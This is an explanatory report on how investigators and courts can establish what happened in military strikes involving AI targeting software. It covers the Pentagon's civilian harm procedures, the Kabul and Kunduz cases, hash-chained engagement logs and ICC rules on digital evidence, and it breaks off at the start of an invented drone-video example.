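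When a program labels a building military with a confidence score of 0.9, that doesn't necessarily mean the label has a 90% chance of being correct. To check, an investigator needs the program's test results as well as the log, and the contractor probably has them. The investigator can then take the objects that scored about 0.9 in testing and count how many were labeled correctly. If only 60 in 100 were, an officer who read the score as 90% trusted it too much, and the investigator would want to know whether anyone had explained the score to that officer.

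The cost of storage is a weak reason to delete footage of a strike. An hour of video at 5 megabits per second is 2.25 gigabytes, so an hour for each of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran would come to about 30 terabytes, which fits on one or two large hard drives. Keeping every surveillance feed from the war would take far more storage.

### The duty to investigate

The law of war requires states to investigate, but it sets few rules about records. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires commanders to report violations by their own people and act on them. In a 2005 study of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) concluded that states must investigate war crimes allegedly committed by their own forces. Human Rights Watch cited the same duty when it called for prosecutions, where appropriate, over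 Minab.

The duty to investigate covers suspected war crimes, and the military usually decides whether to suspect one. If a program misidentified a roof and everyone involved acted reasonably, the state may owe no criminal inquiry. But only the records could show whether they did, so a military that keeps no records may never find grounds to investigate itself.

In 2019 the ICRC and the Geneva Academy, a Swiss law institute, tried to fill in the detail with their *Guidelines on Investigating Violations of International Humanitarian Law*. The 16 non-binding guidelines cover recording military operations before any allegation exists, securing evidence at the scene, and reporting incidents up the chain of command. An early assessment then sends suspected war crimes to criminal investigators, who should be independent, impartial, thorough and prompt. Other possible violations can go to an administrative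 inquiry, which can look at training, orders and equipment. An administrative inquiry probably suits most software failures better, since it doesn't need a suspect.

### How an American inquiry runs

The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) describes the Pentagon's process, which follows a 2023 instruction:

1. A report of harm reaches a command's civilian harm assessment cell, which checks that it gives a time and place and some sign that US forces caused the harm.
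2. The cell or another unit compares the report with records of US operations. If nothing matches, the unit may recommend going no further.
3. A unit that took no direct part in the attack assesses the case using planning data, surveillance video, interviews and outside reports.
4. It decides whether the attack more likely than not caused civilian casualties, and a commander approves the result or sends it back.
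5. The commander may order a fuller investigation, for example if there are signs of misconduct or the assessment left questions open.

The second step can fail unnoticed, because an accurate report from a survivor may match no entry if the military recorded the wrong street or hour for the strike. The instruction therefore calls for suitably wide search windows. The third step bars the people who carried out the attack from assessing it but allows their colleagues in the same command to do so.

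Even a finding of civilian deaths doesn't answer most of the questions in this field. The standard in step 4 applies only to whether casualties occurred, not to whether the attack was lawful or why it went wrong. The instruction lists identifying the causes of harm as one purpose of an assessment. That seems broad enough to include software, but Airwars found no assessment that examined software.

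The result also depends on who counts as a civilian. Southern Command, which runs US operations in Latin America, reported no civilian casualties in 2025, the year it began attacking boats that it said carried "narco-terrorists". Those attacks have now killed more than 200 people, according to Thairath Online, the English site of a Thai newspaper. Officials quoted in *Total Whitewash* (Turse, 2026) called the Pentagon's report "sickening" and a "joke". Even perfect footage of every boat would not change the civilian count if the military classified everyone aboard as a combatant.

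### Kabul, Kunduz and Yemen

On August 29, 2021, the day before the last American troops left Afghanistan, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota in Kabul. The military announced that it had stopped a car bomb, and its most senior officer, General Mark Milley, called the strike "righteous". On September 10 The New York Times published a reconstruction. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group, whose security cameras had filmed him and his colleagues loading water containers. These were probably the packages that had looked suspicious from the air. A week later, Central Command admitted that the strike had killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

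The reporters succeeded because they could reach the street, Ahmadi's colleagues and the office cameras. It took much longer to find out what the drone's operators had seen. The Times sued for the drone footage and published it in January 2022. A year later it obtained 66 pages of the military's investigation, which showed that analysts had reported possible civilian deaths within minutes. In its first public statement, the military had said there was no indication of any. Nobody was punished for the strike. An Air Force general who reviewed the case blamed confirmation bias, among other errors, because people had interpreted each stop in an eight-hour drive as part of a plot.

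In the Kunduz case, by contrast, nobody doubted that the aircraft was American. On October 3, 2015, a US AC-130 gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) hospital in the Afghan city and killed 42 people. MSF, an aid organization, had sent the military the hospital's coordinates days earlier. The US military changed its account several times in the first week, and then the US commander in Afghanistan called the attack a mistake. The reasons for the mistake became public in April 2016, when Central Command released more than 3,000 redacted pages.

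According to the command's summary, the crew was looking for a government building that the Taliban had seized. The building's coordinates led the crew to an empty field, so they searched nearby for a building that fitted the description and settled on the hospital. Later in the flight, the aircraft's targeting system lined up with the correct building, but the crew kept the hospital as their target. They sent its coordinates to headquarters about a minute before firing. Staff there had a list of protected sites that included the hospital but didn't notice the match. Equipment failures had also cut off the aircraft's video and electronic messages.

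The records showed that the targeting computer had the right building and that people overrode it. The ruins alone could not have established this, and an outsider with no other evidence might reasonably have blamed the computer.

Sixteen people received administrative or disciplinary penalties, and none faced criminal charges. MSF asked for an inquiry by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a standing body set up under the 1977 treaty, but the governments involved didn't give the consent it needed. Some facts therefore still depend on the military's account. MSF staff said the attack lasted about an hour, while the US investigation found that it lasted about 30 minutes. A complete firing record from the gunship would show which is right.

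The Pentagon's August 2026 report admits a much higher toll and explains much less. It covers three strikes on Yemen in April 2025, during a campaign against the Houthi armed group:

| Date | Place | Civilians killed | Civilians injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 6 | Sanaa | 5 | 25 |
| April 17 | Ras Isa port | 80 | 171 |
| April 28 | Near Saada | 68 | 47 |

The Department of War's text reverses the Saada figures, giving 47 killed and 68 injured. The table is probably right, because its rows add up to the report's totals of 153 killed and 243 injured.

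The three entries are nearly identical paragraphs. Each gives the kind of operation, the toll and the kinds of evidence used (US intelligence, imagery and public reporting). The unit made no site visits and interviewed no witnesses because the area was contested. It also decided not to pay the families. None of the entries explains why one strike killed 80 people at a port or why another hit what Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) identifies as a detention center.

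Airwars referred all three cases to the military, so the outsiders' list came first here too. Airwars recorded at least 224 civilian deaths in at least 30 incidents during the campaign. On February 1, 2026, nine months after the last of the three strikes, Central Command was still assessing 15 other reports. If all 15 are on Airwars' list, about a dozen incidents are neither admitted nor under review.

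The same report contains a good argument for keeping footage. The US military acknowledged that its April 2018 strike near El Burr, Somalia, had killed a woman and a child. After civil society groups sent new information, US Africa Command re-examined the original video with new methods and interviewed more people. It then accepted that the strike had also killed a teenage boy. If someone had deleted the video in 2019, the command could not have checked the claim this way.

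### Fewer people to do the work

The permanent staff of the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence fell from 40 to 9 by the end of the 2025 fiscal year, Thairath Online reports, citing the center's annual report. Airwars describes wider cuts to civilian protection posts across the department. The 2023 instruction still requires regional commands to have assessment cells and a coordinator, but much of their expert help is gone.

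The effect of the cuts on any particular inquiry is harder to show. The assessment cells belong to the commands, not the center, and a case can stay open for other reasons, such as a lack of access to the site. Secrecy may matter as much as staffing. In the Minab case, sources told CNN that Central Command had "locked down" the interviews so that only a few officers could read them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

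According to Airwars, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress in May 2026 that no country does more to limit civilian harm. The United States publishes more about its strikes than almost any other country, which is why the best-documented cases are American. Investigators of a Russian strike can't expect Russia to publish even a one-paragraph entry about it.

### A log that shows when somebody has changed it

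In Kabul and Kunduz, the public had to trust that the military had kept its records and left them alone. A tamper-evident log reduces the need for that trust. It uses the same kind of hash that investigators compute for a video, but links the hashes together:

1. Each time something happens, such as a recommendation appearing or an officer approving it, the system writes an entry with the time and the user.
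2. It computes a hash of that entry together with the hash of the entry before.
3. It stores the result, which then goes into the hash of the next entry.
4. At fixed intervals, it sends the latest hash to an outside body, which notes when it arrived.
5. If there is a dispute, an investigator gets the entries, recomputes the whole chain and compares the result with the lodged hash.

A simplified example shows why this works. Each new code comes from multiplying the previous code by 7, adding the new entry's number and keeping the last three digits. Suppose somebody later changes the time an officer had an image open from 20 seconds to 200.

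| Entry | Original number | Code | Altered number | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score, in percent | 62 | 062 | 62 | 062 |
| Seconds the image was open | 20 | 454 | 200 | 634 |
| Approval time, 09:14 | 914 | 092 | 914 | 352 |

The outside body has 092 on file, but the altered log ends in 352. In the toy version, a forger could get back to 092 by also changing the approval time to 06:54. A real hash such as SHA-256 prevents this, because nobody has published a practical way to find a second change that cancels out the first.

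The outside body never needs to see the log, and it can't work backward from a hash to the entries. However, if an entry is short and predictable, such as "approved" with a time, someone could hash every likely version until one matched. Adding a long random number to each entry before hashing prevents that. The system should also send hashes on a timetable, whether or not anything has happened, because sending one after every strike would reveal the number of strikes.

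The technique dates back to at least 1991, when Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta described linked time stamps. A company using their method later published a hash every week in the classified section of The New York Times. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann applied the idea to autonomous weapons in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), a paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who want limits on such weapons. They proposed that states record each engagement, including evidence that a person decided to attack. The state would keep the records and give hashes of them to a treaty organization, which could ask to see a record if someone alleged a violation. This would let a government keep its tactics secret until a specific strike is in question.

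Later work makes it easier to disclose only what is needed. Since 2013, web security engineers have built public logs that combine hashes in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until one hash covers every entry. In a log of about a million entries, an investigator can check that a disputed entry belongs using only that entry and 20 other hashes, because 20 rounds of pairing reduce 1,048,576 hashes to one. A military that logged its strike files this way could disclose one without disclosing the others.

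In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips store occasional snapshots of the models they train, so that inspectors could check a developer's account of the training. The chips in a targeting system could similarly sign a hash of the model they load. Investigators who later received a copy of the model from the contractor could use the hash to check whether it was the version that ran on the day of the attack.

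### What the log cannot prove

A tamper-evident log reveals later changes to its entries, but it doesn't show whether they were true when they were made. If Central Command had kept one in February 2026, it would have recorded the Minab school as a military building. That record would still be useful, because it would show where and when the label originated.

The log also omits events that nobody enters. Officers can discuss a target by phone or on a whiteboard, and a unit can use a second, unlogged system. A drone that has lost its radio link can't send a hash before it explodes. Investigators should therefore compare the log with independent evidence, such as the number of missiles a unit drew from its stores. If the unit fired 40 missiles and the log covers only 37, someone has to account for the other three.

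Officers could also rewrite an entry before its hash is lodged. With a daily hash they would have up to a day to do so, and analysts in Kabul suspected within minutes that something had gone wrong. Lodging a hash every few minutes would leave little time for rewriting. Preparing a false log in advance is much harder, since nobody knows beforehand which strike will kill children. The outside body has to require one chain per system, or a military could lodge two and later pick the more flattering one.

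The log is least useful for establishing what people were thinking. An entry may show that an image was open for four minutes, but the officer may have been on the phone, and in a busy room several people may share a login. A very short viewing time is better evidence, because nobody can compare six buildings with recent satellite images in ten seconds.

Finally, a government can refuse to hand over the entries, or lose them. A lodged hash at least shows that a record existed on a given date, which makes it harder for the government to claim that it never had anything to disclose.

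### What states have agreed

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. A group of government experts spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement.

The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (2025) would require states to have "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate incidents that may have broken the law of war. It doesn't mention logs or how long to keep records. It covers only autonomous weapons, not decision-support systems, so it would not have applied to the records in the Minab case.

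The draft discussed at the group's last session, from August 31 to September 4, 2026, asked that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. "Traceable" was the word closest to record-keeping. The transcripts in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) show Mexico and Peru supporting the term, and Human Rights Watch (2026) also urged states to keep it. Britain preferred to refer only to explainability. Its delegate said that traceable usually means being able to "track and reconstruct the lifecycle, data lineage, and decision logic" behind an AI system's outputs, which is almost exactly what an investigator needs.

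States also disagreed over the word "internal". Ukraine argued that the duty to investigate is an existing rule of customary law and not purely a state's own affair. Peru was willing to drop the word. Mozambique wanted to keep it and let each state decide how to carry out the duty. If "internal" stays, a state could comply by holding an inquiry it never publishes.

On the final day, the chair stated for the record that the group's definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon can do, not on its main purpose, according to the United Nations transcript. A drone with both a manual and an automatic mode would therefore count even when a pilot was flying it, so any future rule on logs could apply to every flight and cover the choice of mode. Türkiye, which makes the Kargu-2, declared that nothing in the report should be read as requiring states to share source code or training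 data, which are two of the things an examiner would want most after a wreck has burned.

The group adopted its report by consensus on September 4. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained a week later that a few delegations had forced late changes and that important paragraphs had been cut. At the review conference in November, the United States, Russia and others blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the experts will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and that states will then decide whether to make it binding. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding agreement.

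US policy goes a little further on paper. The Pentagon's 2020 principles for AI include traceability, which means its staff should understand the technology and be able to audit its data sources and documentation. A 2023 declaration on military AI, which the United States drafted and more than 50 states endorsed, also calls for systems that defense personnel can audit. The 2023 instruction on civilian harm directs the Pentagon to collect and archive accurate data on its operations as far as practicable. An official could cite any of these documents to support keeping good engagement logs, but none of them gives outsiders the right to read the logs.

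### Other ways to reach the records

In a democracy, legislators have the most power to obtain these records. The Pentagon published its Yemen findings because Section 1057 of the 2018 defense act requires an annual report to Congress. Congress could amend that section to require each entry to name the software that contributed to the strike. Human Rights Watch has asked for a hearing that covers AI's part in targeting, and *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) sets out what members should ask defense officials about it. Members can also receive secret briefings, but they usually can't tell the public what they learned.

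Freedom of information requests are slow but can work very well. Besides the Kabul files, The New York Times used them to obtain more than 1,300 of the military's assessments of civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria, which showed that assessors had almost never visited a site or interviewed a survivor. Requests work best when they name a specific document, because a request for "the Maven audit log for target X on February 28" is harder to dismiss than one for "all records about AI". Even then, the most useful lines may be blacked out.

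Leaks, such as Bloomberg's account of Minab, are faster but harder to check. A tamper-evident log could make them easier to check, because an investigator could test a leaked entry, together with its 20 supporting hashes, against the hash that the outside body received. Militaries may well see this as a reason not to build such a log.

Contractors hold the model versions, test results and error reports, and sometimes the audit log. A company's engineers may remember a complaint that no officer wrote down. Contracts and secrecy laws stop most engineers from talking, and in an American court the government can try to block disclosure by claiming it would reveal state secrets. Investigators may have more success with the company's contract with the military, which can show whether the military paid for logging and how long the company had to keep the data.

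An attacker's allies sometimes hold copies of some of its records. In June 2015 Dutch aircraft bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, and the explosion killed at least 70 civilians. The Dutch government did not acknowledge its part until journalists exposed it in 2019. An independent commission reported in January 2025 that the Netherlands had relied heavily on American target information without enough insight of its own. Weeks later, the defense ministry found footage of the strike that it had believed lost. Investigators of a coalition attack should ask every member for its records, including members that only supplied intelligence or fuel, and ask again if a member says that nothing survives.

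Investigators can examine captured equipment without the attacker's permission. A drone crew's control station may still hold recordings and settings that were destroyed on the drone itself, and a soldier's phone may hold the unit's messages. The army that captures the equipment is usually the enemy of the army under suspicion, so it has a motive to select or alter what it shows. To address this concern, it can copy the memory at once, in front of an outside witness if possible, and give a hash of the copy to someone else the same day.

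## How criminal courts admit and weigh digital evidence

Prosecutors at the International Criminal Court can put digital material, such as videos and logs, before the judges fairly easily, but persuading the judges to rely on it is much harder.

### Article 69

Article 69 of the Rome Statute contains the main rules. Under paragraph 4, judges may rule on whether any item of evidence is relevant or admissible, taking into account how strongly it tends to prove something (its probative value) and how far it might prejudice a fair trial. A log from a crashed drone is relevant if the drone belonged to the accused's unit. Its probative value is low if nobody can show that it covers the day of the attack. It may be prejudicial if the prosecution hands it over in a format the defense cannot read.

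Under Article 69(7) of the Rome Statute, judges must exclude evidence obtained by violating the Statute or internationally recognized human rights if the violation casts substantial doubt on the evidence's reliability, or if admitting it would seriously damage the integrity of the proceedings. If soldiers beat a pilot until he unlocked his control station, the beating would not alter the flight data inside, so the defense would have to rely on the second ground.

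According to *Evidence in International Criminal Trials* (Hohler, 2026), a set of lecture slides by an ICC judge, the two paragraphs also put the burden on different parties. If the other side challenges an item under paragraph 4, the party introducing it must justify it. Under paragraph 7, the party that wants the item excluded must prove the grounds. ICC judges applied this in 2021 in the case of Al Hassan, a member of the Islamic police in Timbuktu, Mali, when an armed group ruled the city. His lawyers, alleging torture, tried to exclude statements he had made to ICC prosecutors while Malian security services were holding him. The judges admitted the statements.

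A violation must also have led to the evidence. In the case of Alfred Yekatom and Patrice-Edouard Ngaïssona, two militia leaders from the Central African Republic, Yekatom's lawyers asked the judges to exclude evidence that they said was fabricated. According to *The Trial Judgment in Yekatom and Ngaïssona* (2025), a commentary on the international law blog Opinio Juris, the judges found no causal link between any violation and how the prosecution obtained the evidence.

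### Submit now, weigh later

ICC judges now often put off the paragraph 4 ruling. Under this "submission system", they recognize an item as formally submitted and decide what it is worth when they write the judgment. They rule earlier only when they must, for example on paragraph 7. Under the older admission system, they accepted or rejected each item as it came in. The parties must still object when an item is submitted. Ngaïssona's lawyers, for example, contested one batch of Facebook material item by item to assist the judges' eventual assessment (ICC, 2024).

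The volume of evidence is the best argument for the practice. The Yekatom and Ngaïssona trial produced 19,590 documentary items. A judge spending five minutes on whether to admit each one would need about 41 forty-hour weeks. Instead, the judges delivered their verdict about seven months after closing statements, well within the Court's own ten-month limit, as Opinio Juris points out. Waiting also lets judges consider weak items together, since a blurred video that proves little by itself may match a phone record that turns up a year later.

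When judges wait until the verdict to assess the evidence, the defense suffers most, because it doesn't know until then which of thousands of items they will rely on. Heinze, a legal scholar quoted by Justice Info, a news site that covers war crimes trials, did not accuse these judges of hiding their reasoning, because their analysis was thorough. But he warned that if judgments keep running to thousands of pages of combined assessment, they could become a "black box" that the defense can no longer challenge. Investigators are also worse off, because they could learn from rulings during a trial what to collect for future cases. McDermott Rees and colleagues call this approach "laissez-faire" and note that even the final judgment may contain little about how the judges assessed a video.

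Irving and Rewald (2025) shared that concern in *Digital Evidence Before the ICC*, but they think the Yekatom and Ngaïssona judgment shows a way to address it by devoting a separate section to Facebook material and phone records. The judges still reserved the right not to discuss every item of evidence.

The practice probably suits videos better than engagement logs, because a witness may be able to vouch for a video late in a trial. If the judges doubt a log, the party relying on it may need a particular software version or a contractor's test results, and it cannot obtain them after the verdict. Paragraph 4 allows an early ruling, and there is a good case for one whenever guilt depends on what a machine recorded.

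### What judges did with videos and satellite images

In August 2017 the ICC issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, over 33 killings in and around Benghazi. The prosecutor relied heavily on videos from social media that appeared to show him shooting prisoners or ordering others to shoot them, along with witness interviews and the unit's own posts and orders. A second warrant, in 2018, added ten killings, and the prosecutor also offered a forensic examination that had found no sign of manipulation in the video. Nobody objected to this evidence, because the accused takes no part in the proceedings at that stage. The prosecutor also only had to show reasonable grounds. Al-Werfalli died in 2021, before the Court could try him.

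In the case of Ahmad al-Faqi al-Mahdi, the prosecution offered satellite images, photographs and videos of the shrines that armed groups destroyed in Timbuktu in 2012. Situ Research, a New York firm, arranged them on an interactive map so that the judges could choose a site, compare it before and after the attack, and watch the footage from where the camera had stood. Al-Mahdi pleaded guilty, and in September 2016 the judges sentenced him to nine years in prison. They had to satisfy themselves that the facts supported his plea, but no defense lawyer challenged the reconstruction, so the case does not show how such evidence holds up in a contested trial.

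Al Hassan's case went to a contested trial, where the prosecution offered journalists' videos from Timbuktu along with documents and witnesses. In the June 2024 judgment, which convicted him on some charges and acquitted him on others, the judges put considerable emphasis on whether independent evidence confirmed what the videos showed. ICC rules bar judges from making corroboration a legal requirement, but in practice an uncorroborated video carries much less weight.

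The judgment of July 24, 2025, which convicted Yekatom and Ngaïssona, has the most detail on digital evidence. The prosecution offered about 943 items of Facebook material, including private messages, partly to show where Ngaïssona had been and that he had coordinated a militia. The defense argued that nobody had properly authenticated the material, that somebody might have tampered with it, and that people post so much false information on Facebook that the judges should treat all of it as unreliable. Irving and Rewald set out the answers:

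- The material was authentic. Facebook had supplied it through the Irish authorities, and the judges called the suggestion of tampering speculative because nothing supported it.
- The judges refused to presume that Facebook messages are misinformation and assessed them case by case.
- A message has little probative value without testimony from somebody who wrote it, took part in the exchange or otherwise knows about its contents.
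- The internet address behind a post does not prove where its author was.

A prosecutor could expect similar treatment for the drone footage that Russian crews posted on Telegram. Telegram's records might prove that an account posted a clip on a certain day. To show who flew the drone, the prosecutor would want testimony from a crew member.

Judges do not have to believe the evidence they admit. On the charge that Yekatom had used children as soldiers, the judges heard several witnesses who said they had served under him as children. A majority of the judges found none of these witnesses credible, Justice Info reports.

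### Phone records and the Hariri assassination

No court has yet convicted anyone by inferring a person's actions from a targeting log. The closest precedent is from the Special Tribunal for Lebanon, which tried four men in their absence for the bombing that killed the former prime minister Rafik Hariri and 21 other people in Beirut on February 14, 2005. No witness identified the team behind the attack. The prosecution relied on call data records, which list who called whom, when, for how long and through which phone mast.

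The records showed eight phones that called only one another. Their locations followed Hariri's movements for weeks, and they were last used about two minutes before the explosion. To link one of them to Salim Ayyash, analysts used phone mast data to show that it moved together with phones he used openly.

A hypothetical example shows how strong that kind of match can be. If 1 phone in 100 in the city is using the same mast as the secret phone at any moment, the chance that an unrelated phone matches it on three separate occasions is 1 in a million, so about two of the city's two million phones would match by luck. After five occasions the chance is 1 in 10 billion, and luck is no longer a realistic explanation. These figures assume that the occasions are independent, but the phones of two neighbors who work in the same office would match day after day.

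Defense lawyers objected that UN investigators had collected phone records for the whole country without a judge's order, and that a mast shows only roughly where a phone was. The tribunal admitted the records, and in August 2020 it convicted Ayyash and acquitted the other three. In 2022 the appeals judges convicted two of those three on largely the same data, so accurate records can still leave room for disagreement about what people were using their phones to do.

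The prosecution turned the raw records into chronological tables of calls. According to the Leiden Guidelines' *Call Data Records*, such tables are only as reliable as the underlying records, which expert witnesses have to prove. The Guidelines are a set of recommendations on digital evidence drawn from international cases.

When judges infer a fact on which a conviction depends, that fact must also be the only reasonable conclusion from the evidence. The hypothetical drone that kept flying through jamming was probably autonomous on one set of assumptions, but a court could not find that it was autonomous if a pilot might have marked the truck beforehand.

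### What a party has to supply

Hohler lists the questions that judges ask about a document, including whether its source is known, whether a witness has commented on it, and whether other evidence confirms it. For attacks that may involve AI, they lead to roughly these requirements:

| Evidence | What the party should supply | What it can't prove alone |
|---|---|---|
| Video | The earliest copy, a record of how investigators saved it, a witness who filmed it or was there, and location work that another analyst can repeat | Who fired |
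| Satellite image | The provider's original file with its time and position, an image from before the attack, and someone who can explain the resolution | What happened between the two images |
| Expert's reconstruction | Every source file, the measurements and assumptions, and the result when the assumptions change | Anything that the expert added to fill a gap |
| Engagement log | The raw entries, the software version, test results, and a witness who knows how the system writes its records | What the operator was thinking |

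*Old Doubts, New Doubts* (Opinio Juris, 2024) describes a mock hearing that illustrates the objections to expect. The prosecution called an expert to explain how investigators had verified a video of an airstrike in Yemen that they found on Twitter. The defense wanted the judge to exclude the video because its source was unknown, its metadata was missing, and someone had spliced two videos together. It also argued that algorithms had influenced which videos the investigators found. The expert could answer the first three objections with independent footage of the same damage. The last is harder to answer because nobody can produce the clips that a search engine never displayed, but investigators can at least record what they searched for and look on several platforms.

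Judges may also decline to rely on an expert's evidence for procedural reasons. They did so in the October 2025 judgment against Ali Muhammad Ali Abd-Al-Rahman, a militia leader in Darfur, because nobody had properly introduced the material on which lawyers had cross-examined a Facebook expert. Judges may also rely on witnesses when they lack the expertise to assess evidence themselves. In the trial of Dominic Ongwen, a Ugandan rebel commander, they decided that they could not identify the voices on intercepted recordings and relied on witnesses who could. They would probably do the same with voices on a drone crew's radio.

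The Yekatom and Ngaïssona judgment is also the best indication of how judges might treat an engagement log. The judges held that phone records can "generally be presumed reliable", and that a party could rebut this only with specific examples of irregularities. They reasoned that computers generate the records automatically in the ordinary course of business, competent people oversee the process, nobody can alter the raw records, and accuracy is in the phone company's interest.

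The first two reasons would apply to an engagement log if the system writes its entries automatically. The third would apply only if the military had used something like linked hashes. The fourth does not apply, because the military that keeps the log may be the institution under suspicion. Unlike a phone record, which documents an event such as a call at 12:53, a log entry such as "military truck, 0.91" documents a program's judgment. Even a perfectly kept log proves only that the program made that judgment.

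### What secrecy keeps out

An army that holds evidence may be unable to help prosecutors even if it is willing. Wells (2025), in *Battlefield Evidence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Warfare*, explains that militaries classify nearly everything they collect and usually have no legal duty to share it with prosecutors. If the information came from an ally, they normally ask for that ally's permission first. Soldiers may have had only five or ten minutes at the site, so their notes on where they found a device can be thin. Wells expects AI and drones to give militaries much more potential evidence, but also new reasons to withhold it.

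ICC prosecutors can accept documents on a promise of confidentiality under Article 54(3)(e) of the Statute, but only to help them find other evidence. They must also give the defense anything that tends to show innocence. The promise of confidentiality conflicted with this duty in the Court's first trial, of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga. The prosecution held more than 200 documents, many from the United Nations, that might have helped him, and it had promised not to disclose them. In June 2008 the judges halted the case. It resumed only after the providers agreed to let the judges see the documents.

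A targeting log could easily cause the same problem. Suppose an ally of the attacker gives the prosecutor a log in confidence, and it records that the software labeled a clinic as a weapons store. That entry suggests a mistake, which may be the accused's best defense. Prosecutors are therefore better off negotiating permission to disclose such a log before they accept it.

### AI-generated and AI-analyzed evidence

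McDermott Rees and colleagues interviewed 12 ICC judges, 11 of them in office, between October 2022 and March 2025. The judges did not see AI fakes as a major threat to the use of people's own recordings as evidence, though they wanted more training. Their view may be out of date because AI generators have improved a great deal since the first interviews. The European Society of International Law's *Artificial Intelligence and International Criminal Justice* (2026), a one-day conference at the Court, also addressed AI, but conferences do not set trial rules.

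National courts have ruled on video altered or generated by AI. In a 2024 murder trial in Washington State, the judge excluded a phone video that the defense had sharpened with an AI program, because the program had added detail that the camera never recorded and forensic video analysts did not accept the method. In September 2025 a California judge dismissed a civil lawsuit after concluding that the plaintiffs had submitted deepfake video testimony.

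In August 2025 a committee of the US federal courts published a proposed rule for machine output offered without an expert to explain it. The output would have to meet the standards for expert testimony, which include sufficient data and reliable methods, unless it came from a simple scientific instrument. The rule would not bind an international court, but its reasoning would apply well to a targeting program's label, which looks much more like an expert's opinion than a thermometer reading.

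Investigators also use AI to sort through evidence, and that raises fewer problems. If a program picks one relevant clip out of 50,000, the prosecution can verify the clip in the usual way and need not prove that the program works. The defense might reasonably ask whether the program missed clips that would have helped the accused. But with a face match, the program's output is itself the evidence, so the prosecution would have to show how often the program is wrong.

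### What the accused knew and intended

An officer approves a strike on a house because software has marked it as a militant's home, and the strike kills a family. The officer's guilt depends on which of these descriptions fits:

- Intent: the officer knew that a family lived there and wanted to hit them.
- Knowledge: the officer was virtually certain that the strike would kill civilians.
- Recklessness: the officer knew that the program was often wrong and took the chance.
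- Negligence: the officer had no idea that the program was often wrong, but should have asked.

Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, a conviction normally requires intent and knowledge. In the case of the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga, ICC judges held in 2008 that the crime of attacking civilians requires direct intent. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had set a lower standard in 2003. It convicted Stanislav Galić, who commanded the forces besieging Sarajevo, and held that "wilfully" attacking civilians includes doing so recklessly. An officer who recklessly attacked civilians could therefore be convicted under the tribunal's case law but acquitted at the ICC.

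Repetition complicates this. An officer who knows that a third of the program's marks are wrong can't be sure about any one house. If he approves 20 strikes, though, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is:

1 − (2/3)²⁰ ≈ 99.97%

A prosecutor could argue that this officer knew he would kill civilians. The defense would answer that the crime is directing an attack at civilians, and that he expected to find a militant each time. Bo (2025) notes in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that nobody had yet prosecuted a war crime involving AI-enabled targeting, so the argument is untested.

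The same uncertainty underlies a dispute between two law scholars about "accountability gaps", meaning attacks that look like war crimes but for which no one is guilty. Heller (2023) accepts that autonomous weapons will create some gaps but points out that human soldiers create them too. A soldier who fires on an ambulance honestly believing it to be a tank is not guilty of a war crime, however careless he was. Gaps therefore count against autonomous weapons only if they would be larger than those that already exist.

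Heller also thinks that critics exaggerate the problem of shared blame, because a court needs only one person with a guilty mind. If a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones, the officer who activated it may not have known about that fault, while the programmer who tested it did. Heller would convict the programmer of aiding the crime. That might work under some bodies of law, but few programmers would meet the Rome Statute's purpose requirement for assisting a crime. Heller's argument is stronger for an operator who keeps using a weapon after it has gone wrong, because that operator could hardly plead ignorance.

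Bo objects that the word "mistake" often hides preventable military failures. The person who proposes a target blames pressure from the commander, the commander blames the intelligence, and everybody concludes that nobody was at fault. AI adds people and stages to that chain. Courts may also blame the wrong person. Bo cites research on air accidents, which found that pilots kept getting the blame even as automated systems took over more of the flying. She expects prosecutors to turn to failures of supervision and foreseeable risks.

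She also doubts that anybody can compare the two gaps, because nobody has good figures for human targeting errors. Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, replied with laboratory studies of biased decisions and statistics on how often soldiers miss. He added that people sometimes err by ignoring correct information from a machine. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner even though their combat system's data showed it was climbing, not diving.

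Much of the argument between Heller and Bo concerns whether to ban autonomous weapons, and they differ less than they seem to on what a prosecutor has to prove. In Heller's example, a careless soldier escapes conviction because his belief was honest. Bo argues that carelessness can be evidence that the belief was not honest. In *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (Asser Institute, 2026), she argues that a failure to take precautions is not a war crime in itself, but that a gross failure to verify a target can help to prove intent, knowledge or recklessness. She considers the school in Minab so plainly a school that it would be hard to argue that the people responsible had not at least accepted the risk.

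This, like the UN mission's finding of recklessness, is harder to apply to an officer who saw only a military label on a list. An officer who opened a recent picture of the playground and still approved the strike can hardly claim an honest mistake. Bo adds that targeting platforms can flag old data. A log of someone dismissing such a warning would be much stronger evidence than the age of the data.

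### One drone video, from upload to judgment

In this invented case, a drone hits a white van and kills a nurse and her patient. Three years later, the ICC tries the commander who ordered his crews to use automatic mode on that road.

1. On May 3 a 41-second clip from the drone's camera appears on Telegram. A green box with the word "truck" surrounds the van, the drone dives, and the picture cuts out. An analyst saves the post and starts the chain of custody.
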